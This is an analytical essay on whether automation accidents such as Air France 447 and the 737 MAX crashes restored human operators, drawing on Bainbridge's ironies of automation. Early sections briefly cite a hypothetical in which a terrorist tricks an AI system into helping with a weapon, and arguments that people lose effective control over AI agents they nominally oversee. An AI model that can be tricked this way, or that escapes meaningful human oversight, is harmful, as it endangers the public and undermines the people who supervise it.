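# Whether automation accidents reversed or only paused the removal of human operators

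## What would count as an accident reversing the removal of operators?

An operator is a person who carries out a task or directly controls it in real time, such as a pilot, a train driver or a trader. Machines have been taking over operators' work for more than a century, more often in part than in full. Occasionally one of these machines fails badly, as when an aircraft crashes or a trading firm loses most of its capital in a morning. People often expect operators to get the work back after such a failure.

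The expectation appears in psychology, politics and law. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automated systems would always involve people, partly because the public "will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". Two days after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, President Donald Trump wanted pilots who could "easily and quickly take control of a plane", according to PBS's *Trump tweets airplanes are becoming too complex to fly*. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, finds the same intuition behind recent AI laws, that a person should be there to step in and bear responsibility if a machine errs. A looser version concerns future disasters. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* that the computer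 scientist Geoffrey Hinton expects an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl and thinks it may make people "really pay attention", though that would fall well short of restoring operators' jobs.

Not everyone expects this. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that societies often respond to a large shock feebly or in ways that backfire.

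If accidents bring operators back, then a company that removes too many people, or a regulator that lets it, can expect one bad accident to correct the mistake, and waiting to see is at least a defensible policy. If accidents only pause the removal, someone has to decide beforehand how many people to keep, because an accident will not lead to a lasting correction. There may also be nobody qualified to bring back. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that once software does all the junior work in a field, people may no longer have a way to become experts.

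### Removal, accidents and four outcomes

Operator removal is a lasting cut in the number of operators, or in the decisions left to them, because a machine does the work. By this definition, an airline that keeps two pilots in every cockpit but gives more and more of the flying to software has removed operators.

An automation accident is a harmful event in which an automated system's behaviour, or the handover from it to a person, was a main cause. This definition excludes systems that merely perform poorly, which at present are a large group. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) describes a survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain by SHL, a firm that sells hiring assessments. Sixteen per cent said that AI had replaced them and that they had later been asked to return. That share is high enough to raise doubts about how respondents understood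 the question, and it does not show how many of them went back. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) mentions studies in which about a third of companies that tried replacing workers with AI had rehired some or regretted the decision, a figure that combines rehiring with regret. Even if accurate, these numbers mostly concern employers who found that the software did the work badly, so they provide little evidence about the effects of accidents.

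After an accident, things can go four ways. In a reversal, people regain the work or the authority and still hold it many years later. In a pause, people regain the work, or further removal stops, for a limited time before automation resumes. A repair leaves the automation in place and redesigns it, or surrounds it with further automatic checks. In an advance, those in charge take the accident as a reason for more automation. (They may also do nothing, and then the removal simply stands.)

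An accident can lead to advance, meaning further automation. If a bored operator failed to catch a machine's error, the remedy could be a more alert operator or a machine reliable enough not to need one. *Will there be warning shots?* describes a hypothetical case in which a terrorist tricks an AI system into helping with a weapon, and AI companies argue that the system was too dumb to notice the trick, so the world needs smarter ones.

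No fixed number defines "many years", but a reasonable test is whether the new arrangement has lasted beyond the investigation, the lawsuits and at least one round of new equipment, since firms next decide how many people they want when they buy equipment. Some evidence suggests that early judgments can be misleading. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* developed a theory from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, then tested it on pharmaceutical firms. A serious error pushed firms towards safety and away from efficiency or innovation, but the effect weakened with time, and the return to those other activities led to later errors. Staffing changes could last longer than the attention to safety, because a rule or a union contract can keep people in a job after everyone has stopped thinking about the accident that put them there.

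### Numbers, authority and practice

"Putting humans back" can mean having more operators, letting them decide more, or giving them more practice. Any of these can change without the others. A railway can add a second person to a control room and in the same month take away the operators' right to override the signalling computer. An airline can send every pilot back to the simulator without hiring anyone.

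The number of people tends to get the most attention because it is easy to count. Authority is harder to measure because people can hold it on paper without having control in fact. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, argues that each decision to hand a task to an AI system can be sensible by itself, while together these decisions leave people formally in charge of something they no longer steer. Practice gets the least attention. Htin objects that current AI laws require a person's presence but take the person's ability for granted. Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), supports this concern. It concluded that people largely cannot do the overseeing that such policies require.

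An accident can also draw different responses from the firm involved, the rest of its industry and the regulator. A firm facing a lawsuit over a customer's death may bring operators back while its competitors carry on as before. The regulator may require changes across the industry, or write a rule that most firms already meet.

### A warehouse, measured several ways

An invented case shows how much the verdict depends on these choices. A warehouse replaces its ten forklift drivers with automated trucks and one supervisor, who can stop the whole fleet. Two years later, a truck hits a worker in the loading bay. The manager brings three drivers back to drive forklifts in the bay, and six months later lets them go again.

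| | Before automation | Just before the accident | Three months after it | One year after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Ten drivers | One supervisor | One supervisor, three drivers | One supervisor |
| What they may decide | Route, speed, when to stop | Stopping the whole fleet | The same, plus all driving in the bay | Stopping the fleet or any single truck |
| Practice at driving | Daily, for ten | None | Daily, for three | None |

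A visitor who counts the operators after three months finds that people have regained three of the nine lost posts, and might well report the start of a reversal. The same count after a year would indicate only a pause. The result for authority is different because the supervisor has kept a small new power to stop a single truck. If that power lasts for many years, it is a very slight reversal. None of the changes in practice remain.

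How to classify the episode also depends on why the drivers left. Suppose the supplier spent those six months fitting better sensors to the trucks. An engineer would call the episode a repair, with the drivers covering for the trucks until it was done. If the manager had instead decided that the problem was people walking about in the bay, and automated the loading too, the episode would be an advance in automation.

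Other warehouse owners hear of the accident and buy the same trucks with the new sensors. The safety regulator requires a trained person on site at all hours, and newspapers report that humans are back in charge. Our warehouse already has its supervisor, so the rule's only effect there is to stop the owner from going from one person to none, which may prove useful but doesn't bring back the drivers.

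### Bainbridge's ironies

The supervisor who has not driven for two years, but may one day have to, is a small example of the problem Bainbridge described. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

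An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills they no longer practise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may now perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. The operator also needs a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who must act on a sudden alarm has no time to do this. A takeover also usually means that something is already wrong, which makes the job harder than normal.

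Watching is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also saw a deeper difficulty in asking a person to judge whether the computer is deciding correctly, when the owner installed it because it decides better or faster than a person.

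For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response rather than a human one. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not exist. For slower failures, she suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

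A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, looked at three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents, systems that take a series of actions with software tools and little human input. They argue that people who must approve one step after another stop looking closely at what they approve. Their work is a position paper, and part of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation.

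Bainbridge's argument is hard to use for judging accidents because it supports opposite remedies. When a crew fails to rescue an aircraft after the autopilot disconnects, one can conclude that pilots need more hand flying, or that no aircraft should depend on hand flying. The first conclusion favours reversing the removal of operators and the second favours taking it further, and the same accident report can support either. Delay also makes reversal harder. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The invented warehouse could call back three drivers because they had left only two years before. After twenty years, the manager would have to train new ones.

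### Famous cases and the missing comparison

Accidents become famous because many people died, a lot of money was lost, or a government reacted. A warehouse that gives three drivers their jobs back after an accident doesn't get a public inquiry. Well-known cases are therefore a skewed sample. They can show what is possible and how it happens, but not how often. It is also hard to tell whether they make reversals look more or less common than they are. Famous accidents tend to draw a strong official response, which should make reversals look more common. But many of them come from aviation and finance, where automation had money and a long record of success behind it, so human operators may return more readily in ordinary workplaces. The pharmaceutical study largely avoided this sampling problem by including every firm that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and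 2004. A similar study of automation accidents would need a record of the small ones too.

The other difficulty is that nobody can observe the same industry without its accident. The standard cautionary example is nuclear power, where many people blame the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for the end of reactor building in the United States. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*, checked the dates. About 40 per cent of all reactor cancellations came before 1979. Utilities placed their last order in 1978, and every reactor ordered after 1973 was cancelled. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7 per cent a year to about 3, utilities had far more capacity than they needed, and interest rates climbed to around 20 per cent. France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays without a comparable accident.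 Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction, but they doubt it was the main cause and think nobody will ever determine exactly how much each cause contributed.

Anyone who studies operators can make the same mistake, in either direction. The three drivers might have come back anyway, for the Christmas rush. Or suppose the owner had planned to dismiss the supervisor that spring and dropped the plan because of the accident. The accident saved a job, but a headcount wouldn't show it, because the number stays at one throughout. The best available substitutes for knowing what would have happened without the accident are the trend before it, similar firms or countries that had none, and documents from the time in which decision-makers give their reasons. None of these is conclusive, and the reasons people give in public after a fatal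 accident deserve particular suspicion.

Four accidents are old enough and well enough documented to test the expectation. Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew, flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after software acting on false sensor readings repeatedly pushed their noses down. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, with automated trading programs heavily involved. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, when faulty software flooded the market with unintended orders.

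## Did Air France 447 bring hand flying back?

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew, including three pilots so that one could rest while the other two flew. Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest and left two copilots at the controls. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. His colleague on the left had 6,547. The autopilot was on, and the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet near the top of a layer of cloud.

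Searchers took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from the seabed, almost four kilometres down. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, used the recordings to reconstruct the next few minutes almost second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

### The last four and a half minutes

The A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, heated tubes that face the oncoming air and sense its pressure. At 2:10:05 the speed readings stopped agreeing, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that sets engine thrust automatically. The copilot on the right said he had the controls.

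The loss of speed data also changed how the flight computers treated the pilot's inputs. Under the usual arrangement, which Airbus calls normal law, the software stops a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or lose their lift. When the computers rejected the speed readings, they switched to a form of alternate law without that protection. The aircraft also responded to sideways movements of the stick in an unfamiliar way.

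The aircraft began to roll to the right. The copilot moved his stick from side to side, almost to its limits, while pulling it back. Within about ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, a rate it could reach at that height only by losing speed. His colleague noticed that they had lost the speed readings, read out warning messages, saw the climb and asked him several times to descend. The copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

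Starting at 2:10:51, a synthetic voice repeated the word "stall" for 54 seconds. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the copilot set full thrust and kept raising it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

Just then the warning stopped, although the stall continued. The warning depends on sensors that measure the wings' angle to the airflow, and the software disregards those sensors when the measured speed is below 60 knots. Lowering the nose was the correct response to the stall, but it brought the warning back, and raising the nose silenced it again. At least twice, the copilot responded to the returning warning by raising the nose. None of the three pilots had recognised the stall by the time the aircraft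 hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

Albright (2018), a pilot who writes accident case studies, thinks that if the copilot had done nothing, the correct speed readings would have returned and the crew could have switched the autopilot back on. The timing mostly supports this, since no speed display was wrong for much more than a minute in that first phase. But the aircraft had rolled more than eight degrees in two seconds before anyone touched the stick, so someone did have to fly it gently for about a minute.

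### Lost skill or a confusing aircraft

AVweb's *Debate Over Air France 447 Crash Continues Among Pilots* describes a *Vanity Fair* article in which the writer William Langewiesche blamed automation for wearing down the skills of competent pilots and letting others into the cockpit who never had them. Much in the BEA's findings supports him. Neither copilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and the stall warning is very small. They had done their stall exercises at around 10,000 feet, expecting the warning and with their response prepared. An internal Air France review from 2006, which Albright quotes, had already found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly.

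Patrick Smith, an airline pilot and writer, was "steaming mad" at the article. He accepted that hands-on skills had probably declined, but said modern airliners demand newer skills that are just as valuable.

Others put more weight on the aircraft. Its computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed but did not display a message saying so. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to steer, vanished and reappeared several times, and when the stall warning began, the bars indicated that the nose should be slightly higher. Albright adds that the two pilots' sidesticks are not linked, so neither could feel what the other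 was doing.

The BEA compared the accident with earlier flights in which crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews had not used the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, yet their aircraft had not strayed far from their flight paths. Failing to work out the problem was therefore normal for pilots of this aircraft, which suggests a fault in its design or in pilots' training generally. The long pull on the stick was much less normal, and the BEA could offer only possible reasons for it, including shock, a wish to climb out of the cloud and fear of flying too fast. More hand flying might well have prevented the pull, but it is less clear that it would have helped anyone recognise the stall.

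Bainbridge had warned that monitoring does not maintain the skills a person needs to take over. The BEA added that surprise can simultaneously remove a crew's ability to control the aircraft and its ability to diagnose the fault, while the safety model of the day assumed that a crew would have both.

### New probes and an autopilot that stays on

The equipment changed first. Air France had started to replace its airspeed probes with a newer model five weeks before the crash, and the first modified aircraft was ready on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off. The airline finished the replacement by 11 June. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which had earlier decided not to make the change compulsory, now banned the old model from A330s and A340s. By February 2010 Air France had replaced the newer probes with another manufacturer's. These changes made a loss of speed data less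 likely but did not settle who should fly when it happened.

For a time after Air France 447, pilots had to fly by hand slightly longer than before when the autopilot disconnected because of unreliable airspeed readings. In December 2010 EASA told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeed readings had been plausible for 30 seconds, because the aircraft might otherwise pitch up or down suddenly.

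Airbus has since moved in the other direction. Before the accident, it already had a backup speed display, which FlightGlobal described in 2006 as a scale with red and green bands, based on the wings' angle to the airflow, with the instruction to "fly the green". Crews could use the scale only below 25,000 feet, well under the height at which Flight 447 got into trouble. By late 2018, Airbus was developing upgrades to bring its older types close to the standard of the A350, its newest airliner (Airbus, 2018).

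Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes software that estimates airspeed from the wings' angle to the airflow, the aircraft's weight and the load on it, to within 15 knots and at any altitude. Pilots can show the estimate on their main display in place of bad readings, and the computers use it to check the probes that still seem to work. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes a system that can also use engine data, because ice and debris affect an engine less than they affect a small airspeed probe.

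The upgrades also change what the autopilot does. On the older software it needs two airspeed sources that agree, and without them it disconnects, as it did on Flight 447. On upgraded aircraft it stays on with a single source, or with the backup estimate alone. Even with no speed data it can hold height and heading, while the automatic thrust keeps the aircraft in the middle of its safe range. Airbus lists a lower risk of startling the crew with a sudden disconnection as one benefit.

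Two other additions would have mattered in 2009. A red "STALL" message now accompanies the spoken warning, much as the BEA had wanted. In alternate law, the software also limits how far a pilot can raise the nose, which delays a stall if the pilot keeps pulling back. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) gives the share of each fleet that had the main upgrades early that year.

| Upgrade | Effect | A320 family | A330 |
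|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot availability | Autopilot stays on through more system failures | 52% | 25% |
| Digital backup speed | Crew can see an estimated airspeed at any height | 31% | 11% |
| Pitch limit in alternate law | Pilot cannot raise the nose beyond a set angle | 20% | 0% |

The autopilot row includes protection against other faults, such as failed landing-gear computers, so it may overstate how many aircraft would keep the autopilot after losing their speed data. Nearly seventeen years after the crash, the table shows no A330s with the limit on nose angle. New aircraft come with the upgrades, but Airbus has to persuade airlines to install them on older ones, and offers the software free. Airbus puts the reduction in autopilot losses after system failures at 70 per cent. It also reports that the backup speed function activates more than once a day across the fleet, so the original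 fault is still common.

These upgrades repair the automation, and the one that keeps the autopilot on comes close to extending it, because the autopilot does the minute of flying that the crew of Flight 447 had to do by hand. Airbus attributes the upgrades to lessons from events in service and does not name this accident, so nobody can say how much of the work would have happened without it.

### Simulator rules and advice on hand flying

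The BEA asked EASA to require regular practice in stall recovery by hand, including at high altitude, and to build surprise into training. None of its 41 recommendations was for airlines to let crews fly by hand more on ordinary flights. Air France had already added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed in the summer of 2009, which included high-altitude flight in alternate law and an approach to a stall. That September, Airbus recommended similar training to all its customers.

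In November 2013, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a new training rule. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) lists the tasks pilots would have to perform by hand in a simulator: recovering from stalls and from upsets (unsafe attitudes or speeds that can end in loss of control), flying just above the speed that triggers the stall warning, coping with a loss of reliable airspeed, and flying whole departures and arrivals. Airlines had until 2019, a decade after the accident, to comply. The European Union later made upset training compulsory too.

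Flight 447 was only one influence on the American rule. A Colgan Air turboprop had crashed near Buffalo in February 2009 after its crew lost control on the approach. The auditors began with the Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco in July 2013, in which the crew misunderstood the automation and let the airspeed drop.

It is also uncertain how well such training transfers to real emergencies. In a 2013 NASA study summarised by the Inspector General, pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form usual in airline training and without warning. Pilots who had learned a response in the predictable form did not reliably produce it when surprised. The BEA thought it difficult or even impossible to reproduce every kind of airspeed data failure in a simulator.

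The FAA encouraged hand flying on passenger flights but did not require it. Its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in handling errors, and encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when the workload was low. Werfelman's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (2022) reported that the agency was drafting fuller guidance because crews still had trouble managing automation. The final text, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which states that it is not binding, asks that every pilot be "fully capable" of flying manually and that airlines identify suitable occasions for it on normal flights.

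Even an airline that followed all this advice would give its pilots little practice for what happened over the Atlantic. The 2013 alert suggested hand flying outside the airspace where cruising aircraft are separated vertically by only 1,000 feet. That airspace begins at 29,000 feet, and airlines have to use the autopilot there to maintain the separation. Pilots can therefore practise while climbing and descending below that height, where a large aircraft is easier to handle. They depend almost entirely on the simulator to practise hand flying at 35,000 feet.

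### How much pilots fly by hand

The Inspector General's auditors found that the FAA did not know whether pilots were flying by hand more after the 2013 alert. Senior officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but nobody had checked the figure across the industry. Of nine airlines the auditors picked at random, two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot.

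Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This resembled the FAA's advice, but according to the airline's own managers, its pilots rarely if ever flew in such environments. Training was not much better, as none of the initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual flying. A pilot who conducted tests on the FAA's behalf said that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making a mistake while being graded.

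Air traffic procedures were further reducing pilots' chances to fly by hand. By the time of the audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 satellite-guided routes designed for automated flight, and seven of the ten busiest American airports had greatly increased their use of such routes for arrivals between 2010 and 2013. The auditors expected pilots to get fewer chances to fly by hand.

A Flight Safety Foundation study of 2010 tested 30 experienced American airline pilots on manoeuvres using only basic instruments. On a scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, their averages ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, yet 80 per cent of them said that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The study cannot show a decline, because it had no earlier scores from the same pilots, and it did not test everyday flying. It does suggest that a pilot's own account of staying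 in practice is weak evidence of skill. A NASA study of 2014 found that pilots sometimes struggled with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position and noticing that an instrument had failed. A little more hand flying in clear weather would not necessarily improve those skills.

The audit is more than ten years old and was done before airlines had to follow the new training rule. Simulator practice has very probably increased since then, because the rule requires it. There is much less reason to assume that hand flying on passenger flights has increased, because it depends on each airline's policy and the routes increasingly suit the autopilot.

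### The manslaughter convictions

French courts have spent years considering whether the pilots or the companies caused the crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but it still went to trial, and in 2023 a court acquitted Airbus and Air France. The court found that the companies had made mistakes, but that nobody had proved these caused the accident. Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal, but then appealed against it.

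On 21 May 2026, after an eight-week trial the previous autumn, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. The court found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros, which Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) puts at a few minutes of revenue. Both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Airbus (2026) noted that the judgment contradicted the earlier dismissal and acquittal, and also the prosecutors' submissions in the first trial.

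The judgment clears the pilots' names, as the victims' families had wanted, but it does little to settle whether pilots or automation should do the flying. Prosecutors had accused the companies of training pilots badly and of failing to follow up earlier faults in the probes. A company that wanted to avoid another conviction could respond to the training charge with more hand flying and to the probe charge with better sensors and software. Analysts cited by Insurance Journal did not expect the ruling to change how regulators view the crash.

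### What pilots regained

Airliners still have two pilots at the controls, as they did before the crash, although some in the industry would like to allow just one for part of a flight. The BEA was concerned with which copilot should stand in for a resting captain. Air France now has the captain name the stand-in, who takes the left-hand seat and monitors while the other copilot flies.

Official guidance has given pilots more authority, although software has taken over a little of their control in the aircraft. According to the FAA's 2022 guidance, the pilot flying is always in control of the aircraft, whether or not the autopilot is on. But on upgraded Airbuses, the autopilot keeps flying through failures that used to hand control to the crew. Pilots also can no longer raise the nose as far as they like in alternate law, though few will miss that power.

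Practice is the only measure on which pilots made a lasting gain. Stall and upset training is compulsory, and it covers a kind of emergency that Flight 447's copilots had practised only at low altitude, when they expected the warning. But this training takes place in a simulator. Regulators have encouraged hand flying on ordinary flights but not required it, and the 2016 audit found that some airlines discouraged it. The accident led to a fix to that type of aircraft and better preparation for emergencies, but there is no good evidence that it reversed or even paused the shift of everyday flying to the autopilot.

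## Did the 737 MAX crashes return control to pilots?

On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected and left the flying to pilots who were not ready for it. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, the pilots were already flying by hand, and software repeatedly moved part of the tail to push the nose down while they tried to raise it. These crashes look like the strongest possible case for giving control back to pilots.

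### Why Boeing added MCAS

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel the same to pilots as the previous 737, but gave it larger engines, mounted higher and further forward. According to the review the FAA (2020) published when it let the aircraft fly again, in a few unusual situations, such as close to a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than American rules allow. A light column makes it easier to pull the nose up too far.

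Boeing's solution, MCAS, used the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle, or trim it, with switches on the control wheel to avoid constantly pushing or pulling on the column. The column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces on the stabiliser's rear edge. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed a threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser to lower the nose. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

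The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose, but MCAS used the reading from only one. If that reading was falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches.

Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its current position, so any shortfall in the pilot's corrections added up. If each command moved it two units and the pilot reversed only one and a half, it would be five units out after ten rounds. Eventually the pilot could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone. Two cutout switches would stop MCAS by disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor, but they also disabled the pilot's trim switches, so the pilot had to move the stabiliser by turning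 a wheel by hand.

MCAS slightly reduced pilots' authority, because the stabiliser no longer stayed where they had put it, but it did not eliminate any of their jobs or tasks.

### How fast Boeing expected pilots to react

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States and advises the FAA, but cannot make rules. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing assumed pilots would notice at once, because the trim wheel would turn, the column would get heavier and the nose would drop. It also assumed they could counter the movement with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure that included using the cutout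 switches.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly, so it classed the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Less serious hazards have less strict safety requirements, so this assumption made a less demanding design acceptable. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots' responses for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not experience the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading on a real MAX, which corrupts the speed and altitude displays on one side and triggers the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. In March 2016 Boeing revised MCAS to act at lower speeds too, repeated the simulator assessment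 and left the classification unchanged. AVweb's *Review Panel* mentions press reports that Boeing had made the system far more aggressive without informing the FAA.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots could be slow to react to a faulty MCAS activation. In a November 2012 email, which congressional investigators published eight years later, a Boeing employee described at least one simulator session in which company pilots took more than ten seconds to react, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Federal guidelines assumed a reaction time of four seconds. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that a test pilot called the condition "catastrophic". The investigators accepted that Boeing had no duty to disclose the result but found its silence inexcusable, Courthouse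 News reported. A session or two cannot establish how long a typical pilot would take, but test pilots should be faster than most, and airline pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed.

### Two crashes and a remedy that relied on pilots

A Lion Air MAX in Indonesia had the fault on the flight before the first crash. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the stick shaker activated at take-off and stayed on. After several rounds of nose-down trim, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

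On 29 October 2018, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air 610. The two sensors still disagreed by about 20 degrees. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew later extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few activations. All 189 people on board died.

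Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing what a crew might notice after a false angle-of-attack reading. The FAA told crews to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight. It meant this as an interim measure and also instructed Boeing to work on the software. In the meantime, the aircraft's safety depended more explicitly than before on a pilot's quick diagnosis.

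Ethiopian Airlines 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after take-off, its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, used them. By then the stabiliser was well out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up movements from the pilots' electric trim, so the motor was probably on again. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser once more and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

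Some people suspected that the crew could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. The FAA later had Boeing analyse and test these forces, and concluded that the wheel met the rules up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. The directive had failed whether or not the crew could turn the wheel. Of the three crews known to have experienced the fault, one saved its aircraft without the directive, and one crashed after using the switches the directive recommended. Three flights are too few to estimate how often a crew would succeed, but they discredited a design that needed every crew to succeed.

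The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after satellite data and wreckage pointed to a link between the crashes, and the worldwide fleet stayed on the ground. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after more than 60,000 hours of staff work. The grounding paused the aircraft's use but did not return any manual tasks to pilots, because nobody was flying the MAX.

### What changed before the MAX flew again

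The FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a pilot carried out an emergency procedure, whereas President Trump had asked for pilots who could take over quickly. Some of the changes still gave pilots more control over the aircraft.

| Change | What it does | Effect on pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of both sensors | MCAS stays off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees | No new authority; the software checks itself |
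| One activation per event | MCAS cannot act again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value | The pilot's correction now holds |
| Limit on movement | The stabiliser stops while the elevators can still control the nose | The pilot can overpower MCAS with the column alone |
| Cross-check between flight computers | Detects and shuts down faulty stabiliser commands | Pilots no longer need to react fast to this failure |
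| Sensor disagreement alert | Works on every MAX, where before it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | Better information |
| Eight new or revised procedures, and training | Covers MCAS, faulty sensors and unwanted stabiliser movement | More practice |

U.S. airline pilots had to complete the training, which included time in a simulator, before they could fly the MAX again. It prepared them for this kind of failure but did not require more hand flying on ordinary flights, which the FAA had only recommended after Air France 447.

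The new software did return authority to pilots by limiting MCAS to a single activation and restricting how far it can move the stabiliser. Pilots can now override MCAS and have final control of the stabiliser, as they had on 737s without it. But American rules already required that crews be able to counter a failure of such a system without exceptional skill, either by switching it off or by moving the controls in the normal way. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that crews could do this, so officially pilots had never lost that authority.

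The sensor comparison and the cross-check between computers are repairs to the automation. The FAA said that the new software "minimizes dependence on pilot action", and in reviewing the wider trim system it looked specifically for failures that a pilot would have to catch in time. Pilots should therefore rarely need to overrule MCAS, although they can do so more easily than before.

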